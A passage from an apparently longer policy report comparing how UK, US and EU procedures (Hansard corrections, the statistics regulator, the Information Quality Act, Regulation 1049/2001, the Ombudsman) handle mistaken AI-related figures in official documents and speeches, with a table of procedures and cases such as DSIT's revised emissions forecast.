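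DSIT dated its list of changes and included page references, but left out the old numbers. It attributed the change to "new analysis" without mentioning an error. Someone reading only the list would not learn that the estimate had risen a hundredfold, and DSIT had taken the original document off its website. The headline *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026) seems justified.

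The list of changes appears to contain another mistake. In it, DSIT projects that AI computing in the UK could use 0.1 trillion to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year by 2035. *AI's thirst for water* (2025), a post on the government's Sustainable ICT blog, equates 6.6 billion cubic metres with more than half of the UK's water use, so total use is less than 13.2 billion. Even the low end of DSIT's range is more than seven times that. DSIT probably meant litres, which would make the high end about 4% of national use.

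### What the formal procedures can do

| Procedure | Who can start it | What it can compel | Time | Does the original text change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in Hansard (UK) | The MP or minister who spoke | Nothing | A day to two months in recent cases | No, but a link leads to the correction |
| Office for Statistics Regulation (UK) | Anyone | Nothing, but it can criticise in public | Median of 22 days | Only if the speaker or publisher agrees |
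| Information Quality Act request (US) | A person whom the information affects | A reply, and an appeal within the agency | 120 days for the reply | Only if the agency agrees |
| Revising remarks in Congress (US) | The member who spoke | Nothing | Usually five legislative days | Minor fixes and additions only |
| Request under Regulation 1049/2001 (EU) | EU citizens, residents and registered companies | Release of documents, with exceptions | 15 working days, extendable by 15 | No |
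| European Ombudsman (EU) | EU citizens, residents and registered companies | Nothing binding | Three months to answer a recommendation | Only if the institution agrees |

### Britain: Hansard and the statistics regulator

Hansard is the official report of debates in Parliament. Ministers have had their own corrections page since 2007 and use it roughly 100 times a year, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023). The committee heard that readers struggled to find the corrections, partly because the links were labelled only with a code such as "1MC". In April 2024, Hansard opened written corrections to all MPs and promised a central list with weekly updates, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th April 2024* (2024). The original words stay in place, and a footnote in print or a link online points to the correction.

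The House of Commons expects ministers to correct inadvertent errors "at the earliest opportunity", according to a resolution quoted in the Procedure Committee's *Corrections to the Official Report*. But the corrections system doesn't compel anyone to use it. Other MPs can ask for the source of a number in a written question, raise a point of order or call a debate, but a determined minister can ignore all of these. The MP Stephen Timms told the committee that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had made twelve incorrect statements about employment and that nobody had clearly corrected the record.

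Ministers who want to correct themselves can do so quickly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, corrected a figure for critical minerals research funding from £1.5 million to £1.8 million a day after a debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Written Corrections debates in the Commons on 29th Apr 2026* (2026). Murray (2026), another technology minister, wrote to Hansard 23 days after misstating which companies a cybersecurity bill covered. But the Business Secretary took two months to make a correction (Hansard, 2026). No Hansard correction of a figure about AI has come to light.

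The UK Parliament's *Making a correction to Hansard* doesn't allow corrections that update a figure that was right when the MP gave it. A minister who quoted METR's first time horizon for GPT-5 before METR revised it couldn't use a correction to add the new figure, but a minister who quoted the first figure after the revision could.

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) can act without the speaker's cooperation. Anyone can complain to it, and it also looks for problems itself. In the year to spring 2026 it investigated 167 cases, about half of them raised by members of the public. It sent 111 private responses and 19 public ones (OSR, *Annual review of casework 2025/26*, 2026). Half the cases closed within 22 days (OSR, *Annual Report 2025/26*, 2026). It can respond faster in prominent cases. Young (2026), who chairs the authority that OSR belongs to, wrote publicly to the leader of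 the opposition a week after a claim in the Commons.

OSR relies on persuasion and publicity, with mixed results. *DWP corrects 'entirely misleading' Universal Credit claim* (Markson, 2025) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions corrected a press release after OSR objected in public. The Conservative Party didn't amend a chart that made a 6% fall in new housing look like a fall of about half, though OSR had contacted the party about it.

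One case study in the Office for Statistics Regulation's annual review is a useful precedent, though none of them concerns an AI estimate. The public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic had reported that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. The regulator's staff found that the inquiry had not conveyed the model's uncertainty, and that the modelled scenario moved voluntary measures earlier as well as the lockdown. The inquiry accepted the advice, published both sides' letters alongside its report and tightened its checks on later summaries. An official who quotes an AI projection without its range or conditions makes the same kind of mistake.

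OSR could take that case because it was about presentation. Outside official statistics, it doesn't comment on how a model produces its numbers. So it could have criticised DSIT for not explaining its emissions figures clearly, but probably not for publishing figures that were a hundred times too low.

### The United States: agencies and Congress

The Information Quality Act of 2000 allows people to ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to tighten their procedures. Agencies now have 120 days to respond to a request unless the requester agrees to wait longer, a limit that NIST (2019) and other agencies adopted. They must reply point by point and have different officials hear any appeal, according to the Competitive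 Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*.

Enforcement is weaker. A lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, told E&E News that requesters still had no direct appeal outside the agency. The institute later complained in its *CEI Letter to OMB* that NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't answered two requests it had filed in 2019.

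The Act also doesn't cover many of the places where AI figures appear. It applies to federal agencies but not Congress, so nobody could have used it to challenge the Senate staff's projection of 97 million lost jobs. Press releases are exempt, according to *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025), a review by OIRA, the OMB office that oversees the process. Some agencies also set short deadlines. On its *Request for Correction* page, the Department of Energy asks people to submit requests within 60 days of publication, whereas Carbon Brief's article came eight months after DSIT's projection.

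Vought set higher standards for "influential" information, including a clear account of assumptions and uncertainty. A number counts as influential for a particular decision if officials would have found it hard to reach the same decision without it. Few of the misread AI figures would count as influential, because the speakers mostly added them to arguments that didn't depend on them.

No request under the Act to correct an AI figure has come to light. The closest known case is an industry group's challenge to an Energy Department report on the power grid. The report followed an executive order that cited rising demand from AI and data centres. Advanced Energy United's *DOE's Resource Adequacy Report* argues that the findings could keep old power plants open at consumers' expense, but it isn't clear that the group used the Act. Few people seem to use the procedure at some agencies. The Nuclear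 Regulatory Commission received no requests between 2003 and 2022, according to its *Information Quality* page. Agencies must post requests and replies online, but GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2015 that OMB had given them no specific guidance on how to make these easy to find.

Members of Congress can ask permission to "revise and extend" their remarks in the Congressional Record, but in the House they can make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to the words they spoke. Additions appear in a different typeface, so a member can add the right figure but can't remove the wrong one. House committees apply the same limit to hearing transcripts, so the witness who answered "yes" about DeepSeek's $5.6 million couldn't later change the answer to "no".

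### The European Union: documents and complaints

Regulation 1049/2001 gives people a right to see documents that EU institutions hold. If an institution refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to court or to the Ombudsman. An institution that hands over the documents has met its obligation under the regulation, even if they show that a published figure is wrong.

The regulation can still help outsiders find where a figure came from. Scientists got a list of sources they could challenge through Kris Shrishak's request about von der Leyen's claim about AI and human reasoning, but the Commission did not change the speech.

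The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration, either after a complaint or on her own initiative. The way an institution handles questions about a mistaken forecast in a speech can count as maladministration, though the forecast itself may not. The complaint that followed Shrishak's request therefore concerned the use of ChatGPT rather than the date in the speech.

The Ombudsman's known AI inquiries don't concern figures either. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three, on the development of AI standards, the use of AI to judge funding bids, and gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice. An earlier inquiry, opened in 2024, was about how the European Commission chooses and uses AI. The Commission answered that it had no standard process for verifying its AI tools and left verification to whoever ran each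 system. If staff use AI to find figures for a speech, it may be unclear who should check them.

### How researchers mark their own revisions

Official texts often contain wrong figures because a source changed after someone copied from it. METR marks revisions fairly clearly on its website, with version numbers and separate posts about mistakes, but a civil servant with a chart saved in August 2025 would have no reason to look there.

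Epoch AI puts a date on its trends page, so an old number is easy to recognise if the person quoting it included the date. Revisions to its paper on training data are harder to trace, because the old and new versions share a web page.

The AI Index comes out once a year, so its readers learned of the revised training-data forecast ten months late. The International AI Safety Report has published shorter updates between its main editions, which reduces the delay for people who follow it. Anyone who keeps an old copy of any of the four sources has to go back and check for corrections. The same is true of a withdrawn paper, because a saved PDF won't show the withdrawal notice.

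### Why a speech is harder to correct than a report

DSIT could correct its annex by removing a passage and issuing a new version. A speech transcript can't be corrected that way, because it records what someone said, and replacing the wrong number would make the record false. The correction has to go next to the original or elsewhere. Parliament can add a link to the correction in its own transcript, but not in every news story and video that repeats the speech.

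A speech also has no footnotes. Von der Leyen gave two dates but nothing her listeners could check them against, whereas Gabbatiss could test DSIT's emissions figure because the annex gave the data-centre capacity behind it. The speaker may not know the source of a number, since a speechwriter or an adviser may have supplied it. But DSIT has since named the consultancy whose projections of computing demand it used and the firm that helped to build its model, so a critic knows whom to ask.

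Most of these speeches also took place outside a parliament. Von der Leyen was at a budget conference, Trump at a party dinner and Sacks on his own podcast, where no corrections page exists. The Office for Statistics Regulation does at least consider the setting when it decides whether a claim is misleading. According to its *Raise an issue*, it distinguishes speeches and publications from off-the-cuff remarks and considers whether the speaker's office would lead people to expect authoritative numbers.
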